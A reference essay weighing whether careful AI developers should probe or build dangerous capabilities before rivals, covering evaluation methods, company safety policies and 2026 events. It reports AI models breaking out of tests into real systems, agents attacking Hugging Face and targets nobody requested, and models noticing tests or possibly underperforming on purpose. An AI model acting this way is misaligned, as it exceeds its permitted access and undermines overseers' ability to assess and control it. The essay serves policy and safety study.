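# Whether careful actors should explore dangerous AI capabilities before others do

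## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the public bodies that test it, deliberately investigate how much harm AI systems could do, including whether a model can break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon, or evade the people supervising it. They often justify this work by arguing that someone less careful will learn what these systems can do, so careful people should learn it first. Some developers use the same argument to justify building more capable systems. Opponents reply that the investigation can itself do serious harm, and that its findings can reach the less careful people the investigators wanted to beat.

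Suppose a developer has trained a new model and suspects that it can find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The version intended for customers refuses most requests to attack a computer, so testing that version would mostly measure the refusals. To learn what the model can do, staff would have to weaken the refusals, give the model hacking tools and let it try. The test might produce working attacks on software that banks and hospitals run, or the model might escape the test and get into someone else's network. If staff skip the test, they can only guess at the model's abilities while competitors train similar models.

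OpenAI faced a version of this choice in August 2026 with a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but continued testing the model. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold. One test used 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), which OpenAI then had to start reporting.

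### The five premises

Exploration here means deliberate work to find out, or bring about, what an AI system can do at its most dangerous. The careful actor is the party that claims it would explore with more safeguards than others; whether it does so is an open question. The rival actor is whoever would reach or use the capability if the careful actor held back, and may be hostile or merely less careful. With those terms the argument has five premises:

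1. A rival actor will reach the capability soon if the careful actor does not.
2. That rival is hostile or less careful.
3. Finding the capability first gives protection that no safer route gives.
4. The harm that exploration risks is smaller than the harm it averts.
5. It is permissible, or even required, to expose other people to that risk for this reason.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states premises 1 to 3 almost in full. In this April 2026 announcement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would give selected companies an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said it was hurrying because "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to actors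 with no commitment to using them safely. Premise 4 requires an estimate of the risk created by finding the flaws, which the announcement does not give.

Who counts as a rival in premise 1 depends on how the capability spreads. A competitor might train its own frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. Somebody might also publish an equally strong open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the rival need not be a company. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, mainly tested frontier models for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but included open-source ones where they helped to show how capabilities spread.

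Premise 3 depends on the head start, the time between when the careful actor finds a capability and when a rival has it. A developer that finds a thousand software flaws a week before its rivals do gains very little if the repairs take a year. The premise also requires exploration to add something to what defenders and governments can do without it. Defenders can repair software with the tools they already have, and governments can prepare for a capability that nobody has yet demonstrated.

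Premise 5 has a weaker form and a stronger one. In the weaker form, the careful actor is permitted to take the risk. In the stronger form, it has a duty to take the risk, and is to blame if it declines and leaves the discovery to less careful actors. Company documents contain both kinds of reasoning. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause for when another developer releases a highly dangerous system. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI may then tolerate more danger in what it deploys itself, if certain criteria are met. The clause concerns release, not testing, but the permission depends on what a rival has done. Anthropic comes closer to a duty. In its report on *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Business Today (2026)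 describes the company's reasoning that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so it is essential that developers focused on safety stay at the frontier.

A duty to explore dangerous capabilities needs more support than a permission to do so. Suppose five careful developers could each run the same test. Perhaps each is permitted to run it, but it does not follow that all five must. Once one has run it and warned the rest, a second run adds little protection and repeats the full risk. A duty to explore therefore requires the further claim that nobody equally careful is going to do it.

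### Three kinds of exploration

Exploration covers three activities with very different risks: measuring what an existing model can do, training a model to be more dangerous in order to study it, and building a more capable model. Someone can accept the five premises for measurement without accepting them for the other two.

Measurement usually carries the least risk, because the model already exists. Methods used by the British institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) include having experts try to break a model's safeguards, giving models longer tasks to carry out semi-independently, and running "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. A poor result in any of these proves little, since the tester may have gone about it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot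 do* (2024) says that a test shows the least a model can do, and that protective measures have to go beyond that by an unknown margin.

Testers narrow the margin by elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, extra tools or further training. The institute's guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, treats it as the way to avoid underestimating a model. But a good elicitation method works for anyone who has it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities from methods for eliciting more dangerous ones. It expects competitors to gain from sharing some test results, but calls the elicitation methods potentially sensitive to share.

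Safeguards-off testing also reduces the model's trained refusals or the filters around it, so that testers can see its full capability. Some developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, trained only to carry out requests. Results from such tests describe the model without its protections. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get at surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of one set of simulated hacking tests, but added that the figure did not describe normal use.

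Containment is the set of technical and organisational barriers meant to keep such a test from affecting anything outside it. The usual technical barrier is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run code without reaching the internet or the developer's other machines. The organisational barrier is people instructed to stop the test. Under the rules that OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alarm about a serious breach goes to its safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wrote those rules after its containment had failed. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.

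Training a model to be more dangerous creates a hazard that did not exist before. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic proposed training traits such as deception into small models so that researchers could isolate the traits and study how they change with scale. It acknowledged that doing this with larger models "carries obvious risks", and said it did not plan to do so with models capable of serious harm. That restriction makes the experiment safer but probably less informative. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic argues that large models are qualitatively different from small ones and change in sudden, unpredictable ways. If so, studying a small deceptive model may reveal little about a large one.

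The same observation leads Anthropic to the riskiest activity, building a more capable model. Anthropic wrote that its most serious safety concerns might only arise in systems near human level, in which case researchers who stay far behind the frontier could never study them. It also acknowledged that research done for safety's sake could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that if competition makes developers replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

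Building is also harder to undo than the other two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a developer can end the risk from using a model by withdrawing the product or stopping internal use, but that the model can still be stolen for as long as its weights exist. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a planned model's capabilities and to refrain from building it if their safeguards could not handle them. The suspicious developer had already built its model before anyone asked about a test.

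The ranking by risk holds only when the models are similarly capable. Measuring a very capable model with poor containment can do far more damage than a deceptive model too weak to act on its deception. The failure in 2026 occurred during measurement.

### A simple weighing

Premises 1 to 4 concern chances and amounts, so a small sum can show how they depend on one another. The sum is this reference's own illustration and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

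- p, the chance that a rival gets the capability even if the careful actor holds back
- d, the amount by which exploration raises that chance
- k, the share of the harm that preparation averts
- H, the harm if a rival gets the capability and nobody is prepared
- A, the expected harm of the exploration itself, for instance from a test that escapes

If the careful actor holds back, the expected harm is pH. If it explores, the rival's chance rises to p + d, preparation cuts the damage to (1 − k)H, and the exploration adds A. Exploring therefore lowers expected harm when

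(p + d)(1 − k)H + A < pH,

which rearranges to

k(p + d) − d > A/H.

The term people most easily forget is d. Theft of the model would raise it, and so would an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished the hazard of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from the hazard of an idea alone, since showing that something is possible can lead others to work on it. A careful actor can do a lot to limit the spread of data. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, its in-house group for testing dangerous capabilities, withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, because nobody had patched them yet. Ideas are harder to withhold. For example,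 Anthropic could not warn the world that a model can find such flaws without also informing its rivals.

Three sets of numbers show how much turns on d and k.

| p | d | k | k(p + d) − d | Exploring lowers expected harm if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.165 − 0.05 = 0.115 | A is under 11.5% of H |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.055 − 0.05 = 0.005 | A is under 0.5% of H |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.04 | never |

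The first two rows differ only in the value of preparation, which falls from 30% of the harm averted to 10%. This reduces the acceptable risk from exploration by a factor of 23. In the last row, the rival was unlikely to get the capability, and exploration doubles its chance. Exploring then does more harm than good even if no test goes wrong. Exploration can be worthwhile only if k exceeds d/(p + d), which is about 9% in the first two rows and 50% in the last.

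The last row resembles a case that Bostrom took from military research. A country far ahead of its enemies may weaken itself by inventing the next weapon early, because its secrets leak and everyone gets more destructive weapons sooner. He suggested that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. By contrast, when p is close to 1, exploration can hardly raise the chance any further, so d has to be small. Much of the case for exploring therefore depends on premise 1.

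H should cover only the harm that the capability adds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes the matching measure for misuse, which is the advantage a determined user gains from a model over search engines, open documents and ordinary software. H also depends on Premise 2, since a rival who is neither hostile nor careless would do little harm. k should count only the protection that safer routes would not have provided, and it is zero if nobody acts on the finding. Anthropic did act on a finding when it released Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks as a primary reason for that decision. A changes from one model to the next because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the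 models become more capable. The calculation leaves out timing. If exploration left p unchanged but brought the rival's success forward by a year, the calculation would count no harm from the earlier date, even though everyone would have a year less to prepare.

The sum also leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. A has the same value whether the risk falls on the developer's own staff or on a hospital that has never heard of the test. METR objected that developers who build models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. Exploration could satisfy the inequality by a wide margin and still be open to that objection, so the argument needs premise 5 as well as premise 4.

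## The case for careful developers reaching the frontier first

Some developers apply the argument to building more capable models, the riskiest kind of exploration. They hold that people who take the dangers seriously should be among the first to have the most capable models, because the most useful safety research needs those models and because leading companies influence how the rest behave. OpenAI took this position early, writing in its 2018 Charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to affect how the technology turned out, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2023 the company published the first full defence of this view, *Core views on AI safety*.

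The defence starts from a forecast by Anthropic, which put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%, largely because the computing power used for the biggest models had been growing tenfold each year. Anthropic wrote that it might have preferred the change to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected. The forecast supports Premise 1, that a rival will soon get there anyway, because if computing power drives progress, other companies can buy it too.

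### Why safety research might need frontier models

One of the four reasons Anthropic gave for doing safety research on frontier models was that some problems might appear only when models are near human level. A model has to understand its own situation before it can plan around its training, and it has to be fairly capable before it can fool the people who check it. Researchers who have only weak models may spend years on problems that never arise.

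Another reason was that some safety methods only work on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. A weak model criticises and argues badly, so a failed trial with one is little evidence that the method itself is bad.

Anthropic also wanted to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow. A method that works on three small models might fail on a larger one, and nobody can be sure without training the larger one. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence, and Anthropic expected this to require large models. This is plausible, since governments seldom stop a profitable industry because of a theory alone.

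All four are good reasons to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to build them, because researchers might be able to use someone else's. Anthropic addressed this in a footnote. It thought safety researchers had to develop such models in-house because ordinary customers can query a model but cannot examine its internal workings or retrain it freely. Later events partly support this view. When Anthropic gave an outside evaluator unusually deep access in October 2026, it still withheld the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But developers choose to impose that restriction and could lift it.

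The four reasons also do not show that a careful developer should come first. A company three months behind the leader could do nearly all the same research. Anthropic's early conduct fits the more modest aim of staying close to the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and then offered it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It generally did not publish its capabilities research because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

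Anthropic said it faced a difficult trade-off between hastening dangerous technology and falling too far behind to study it. The right balance depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which Anthropic did not claim to know. If existing methods are nearly enough, it matters little whether Anthropic takes part. If the problem is hard but solvable, a careful developer might find the solution, and Anthropic expected to be most useful in this case.

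It also described a "pessimistic scenario", in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people and so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were only nearly unsolvable, those institutions might instead halt AI development while safety research caught up.

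That duty would be hard to carry out in time. Anthropic acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test for deception may be honest, or it may be good enough at deception to pass. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would eventually tell the two apart. Until it does, the alarm might sound only after someone, possibly Anthropic, has built the dangerous system. In the meantime, the company set itself the strict rule of assuming that it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. But it did not define "sufficient", and because it makes its money by selling models, it has a motive to decide too early that the evidence is sufficient.

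### Influence on other developers and on the law

The case for leading the field, rather than keeping up with it, depends mostly on influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the mechanism a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic aims to show that responsible practices are possible and then let ordinary competition spread them, rather than to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

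Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He reports that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry. A leading company can also show lawmakers that a proposed rule is workable by following it first.

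Amodei admits that a developer pays for this influence. The race to the top works better for the leader, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to lead. If Anthropic could pull others upwards from second place, it could keep much of the influence and give them less to chase. Racing for capability in order to win the race on safety makes rivals run both races, and thezvi thinks that a bad exchange because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. (Whether a leader really speeds up the field, or only spreads the same progress more evenly, is a question about premise 1.)

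He also has a smaller doubt about the hiring story. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic know what it likes to hear, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, and other companies may then overrate its importance. Amodei's evidence is also his own recollection. The adoption of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, is a better example. OpenAI promised to accept them soon after Anthropic did in September 2026, and a White House accord with several developers later advocated similar steps. Even this is not a clean test of influence, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July, which gave OpenAI its own reasons to invite outsiders in.

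OpenAI now relies more on the benefits of AI than on influence when it explains why it builds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They mention scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks, and say that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. The point about competition is in tension with the case for a careful leader, because if many strong developers are a safeguard, no single one of them needs to reach the frontier first.

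### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer that builds frontier models to make them safe needs some rule for when to stop. The three best-known companies taking this approach have all written rules that depend partly on what their rivals do.

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. A clause in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised in April 2025, applies when a rival is careless. Suppose another company releases, without comparable safeguards, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Strict filters on OpenAI's own model would then prevent less harm, because anyone they blocked could use the other model. In that case OpenAI may lower its requirements for that capability, but only after it confirms the release and judges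 that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay better than the rival's sets only a relative minimum. To use invented numbers, if the rival's filters stop half of dangerous requests, OpenAI's could fall from 95% to 60% and still be better. If the rival's then fell to 30%, OpenAI's could fall to 40%. Only the judgement about overall risk could stop this decline, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The requirement may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

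Google DeepMind similarly wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

In 2023, Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, included a pledge to pause if its safeguards could not keep up, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and other outlets reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less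 safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The reasoning is consistent with premise 1. It also removes the pledge when people would most want one, which is when several companies are close together and under pressure to hurry. Amodei estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a lead of a few months counts as significant, the new policy would seldom require Anthropic to pause.

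### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published seven months after the change, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

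He also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their dangers, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wrote that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

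In *Core views*, published in 2023, Anthropic argued that researchers needed more capable models to find the problems worth studying. Three years later, its chief executive thought that researchers had such models and needed time. Someone who accepted all of the 2023 argument for building could now favour slowing down for the same reason, which is to give researchers what they need.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators continuing access so they could check its practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, he wanted to keep the American lead over China. The Indian Express'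 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against theft of models. Such measures are meant to make premise 1 less true by delaying the rival so that the careful actor can wait.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Altman said that OpenAI would accept them too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. These replies committed the companies to little beyond evaluators, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies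 could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not protect against a model that escapes or is stolen before release.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as saying Amodei's plan is meant to hold back China's AI. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on a pace for AI development.

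In October, six evaluators from METR received Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors have, CNA reported. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR's terms are a real check on Anthropic, though Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

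On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, or longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. In his second essay Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, and to require safety to keep pace with capability across the frontier.

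OpenAI published its own proposal that day. It asked for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

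### Whether the careful developers have stayed careful

Critics say that these companies broke promises not to push the frontier. Anthropic's public promise was weaker than critics sometimes suggest. It said that it did not wish to speed up progress, but argued in the same essay that it had to work with frontier models. Some critics add that its leaders gave early supporters a firmer assurance in private. Either way, the company's conduct changed. It held Claude back in 2022, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its peers on most of the common tests. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, by late 2026 METR had used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

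On that estimate, a developer that works at double speed for a year, with six weeks off, still makes as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because rivals are so close, and he may be right relative to them. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which it first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

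The pattern may be older than Anthropic. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei arguing there that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it would have time to make them safe. The result was GPT-3, and by Hao's account its release in 2020 led researchers at Google and Meta to pursue larger models of their own. If so, a plan meant to give OpenAI time for safety work also helped create competitors, which reduced its lead.

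In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects more to AI companies policing themselves than to their record. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei said so. Karpf does not think companies in this position should police themselves, even if the concern is sincere.

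Competition also makes it hard to say what "careful" means. If it means having more safeguards than others, a company can stay careful while its standards fall, as long as everyone else's fall too. The company itself can also change in ways that outsiders struggle to assess. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

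The developers accept part of this. Amodei writes that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes but has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also says that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is close to Karpf's position. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. Both companies concede that it is hard to stay careful alone, but neither concludes that it should leave the frontier until the rules exist.

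Amodei keeps building AI because he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. thezvi replies that only the worry about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that every relevant party joined. If so, his case for building depends on premise 1 and would fail under a treaty that others kept. If not, he wants to build AI for its benefits, and the danger from rivals is only part of his reason. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

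## The case for testing dangerous capabilities without advancing the frontier

A developer that promises to stop if AI proves unsafe needs a way to find out whether it is. Many researchers and evaluators think they can learn a great deal without building the next model to see what it does. They can test existing models as hard as possible and study traits such as deception in models too small or too well contained to do much harm. On this view, neither kind of work gives anyone a reason to build a stronger model.

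This view accepts the five premises as applied to testing existing models, but not to building more capable ones. Its main argument is that a model has its abilities whether or not anyone looks for them, so a developer that declines to test an existing model does not remove the danger and misses the warning a test could give. Testing also does little to help a rival get the capability, provided the testers keep their methods and findings secure. Training a stronger model is harder to defend this way, because the danger would not exist until somebody built the model.

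### The steps of an evaluation

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues set out the general method for testing dangerous capabilities. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, so the method came partly from the companies it was meant to restrain. They drew on early tests by ARC Evals (now METR) of whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help.

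Testers first choose a specific route to harm, such as a novice using the model's advice to make a known pathogen, since "biology is dangerous" is too vague to test. This choice limits what they can find, because they are unlikely to detect a danger that nobody thought of.

They then build tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, since they cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. They might ask the model to find a mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure, or to break into a practice computer system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends checking that scores on a stand-in task predict scores on similar tasks before relying on it. It also measures the model's advantage over ordinary tools with an "uplift ratio", the success rate of people with the model divided by that of people without it. For example, if 10% of novices succeeded with a search engine and 30% succeeded with the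 model, the ratio would be 3. The ratio can mislead when few people succeed. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a ratio of only 2 but produces ten times as many newly capable people. Trials with people, such as one that put novices in a real biology laboratory, can take months, so developers rely heavily on automated tests.

The next step is elicitation, because a model's first attempt may be far from its best. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its results, so earlier tests would have underestimated what it could do.

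Testers then compare the best result with a threshold, which they should fix in advance because a company with a finished model and waiting customers will be tempted to decide that a high score is acceptable. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a cautious rule, under which a model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself. Their examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Separate tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, assess how likely it is to use its abilities harmfully.

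Finally, the result has to affect what the developer does. After a bad result, the developer could delay a release, or halt a training run while researchers look for the cause, change the training or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, because such promises make a bad result harder to act on.

As of 2026, almost every frontier developer tests for dangerous capabilities, although some do it much more rigorously than others. Several developers now say that their tests cannot rule out serious help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, as OpenAI said of Astra's hacking ability. Models have also become better at noticing tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a Claude 4.6 model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of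 alignment. A model that notices a test of its abilities could also do badly on purpose, and testers might then underestimate it.

### Testing early enough

Many developers' safety policies concentrate on testing before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this can be too late. An AI model can hurt the public before it is released, whereas an unsold car rarely does. Someone might steal the model, or an employee might misuse it. The model might also act on goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. All of this could happen before the final tests, and a model could misbehave even during training.

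METR's objection affects when developers should test but doesn't weaken the case for testing. METR wanted developers to keep testing before release, but to start earlier, at the latest before staff begin using a model widely, and to improve security and monitoring inside the company. Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended testing weaker models before a training run and testing the new model at intervals while it trains.

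Earlier tests are less informative, though. If models change as suddenly with size as Anthropic argues, a small model can pass every test and its larger successor can still be dangerous. The developer can then find out only by building the larger model, which someone who supports measurement alone should oppose, at least until the developer has safeguards that could cope if the model proves dangerous. Testing early also does not make the test itself safe, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

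### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

Timing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it. Users can remove the model's refusals, so testers may learn little from the released version about what a determined attacker could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out by taking the attacker's role.

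In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

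Testing only the released model would have been misleading. It scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The altered model scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

However, the altered model beat o3 on only one of four internal biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model.

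The hacking training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out several stages of an attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones.

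OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. But small additions can accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised the best open-weight score by three points, the score would rise 30 points, even though no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds. They also acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and included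 no real zero-day flaws, and their tools were fairly simple.

OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review the work rather than repeat it because the training took so many resources. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could complete within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one more as partly addressed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

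OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to set clear criteria for the High threshold. It first replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later said that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not show them to METR. This gap matters because o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, so a later model's classification might depend on the fourth. Outsiders cannot tell from the altered gpt-oss's published scores how close it came to High.

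The experiment shows that a developer can look for a model's worst uses without advancing the frontier, since o3 was already more capable on most of the tests. It partly supports Anthropic's claim that safety research needs a frontier developer's resources. But OpenAI used those resources to study a model it had already trained, and didn't need to train a stronger one.

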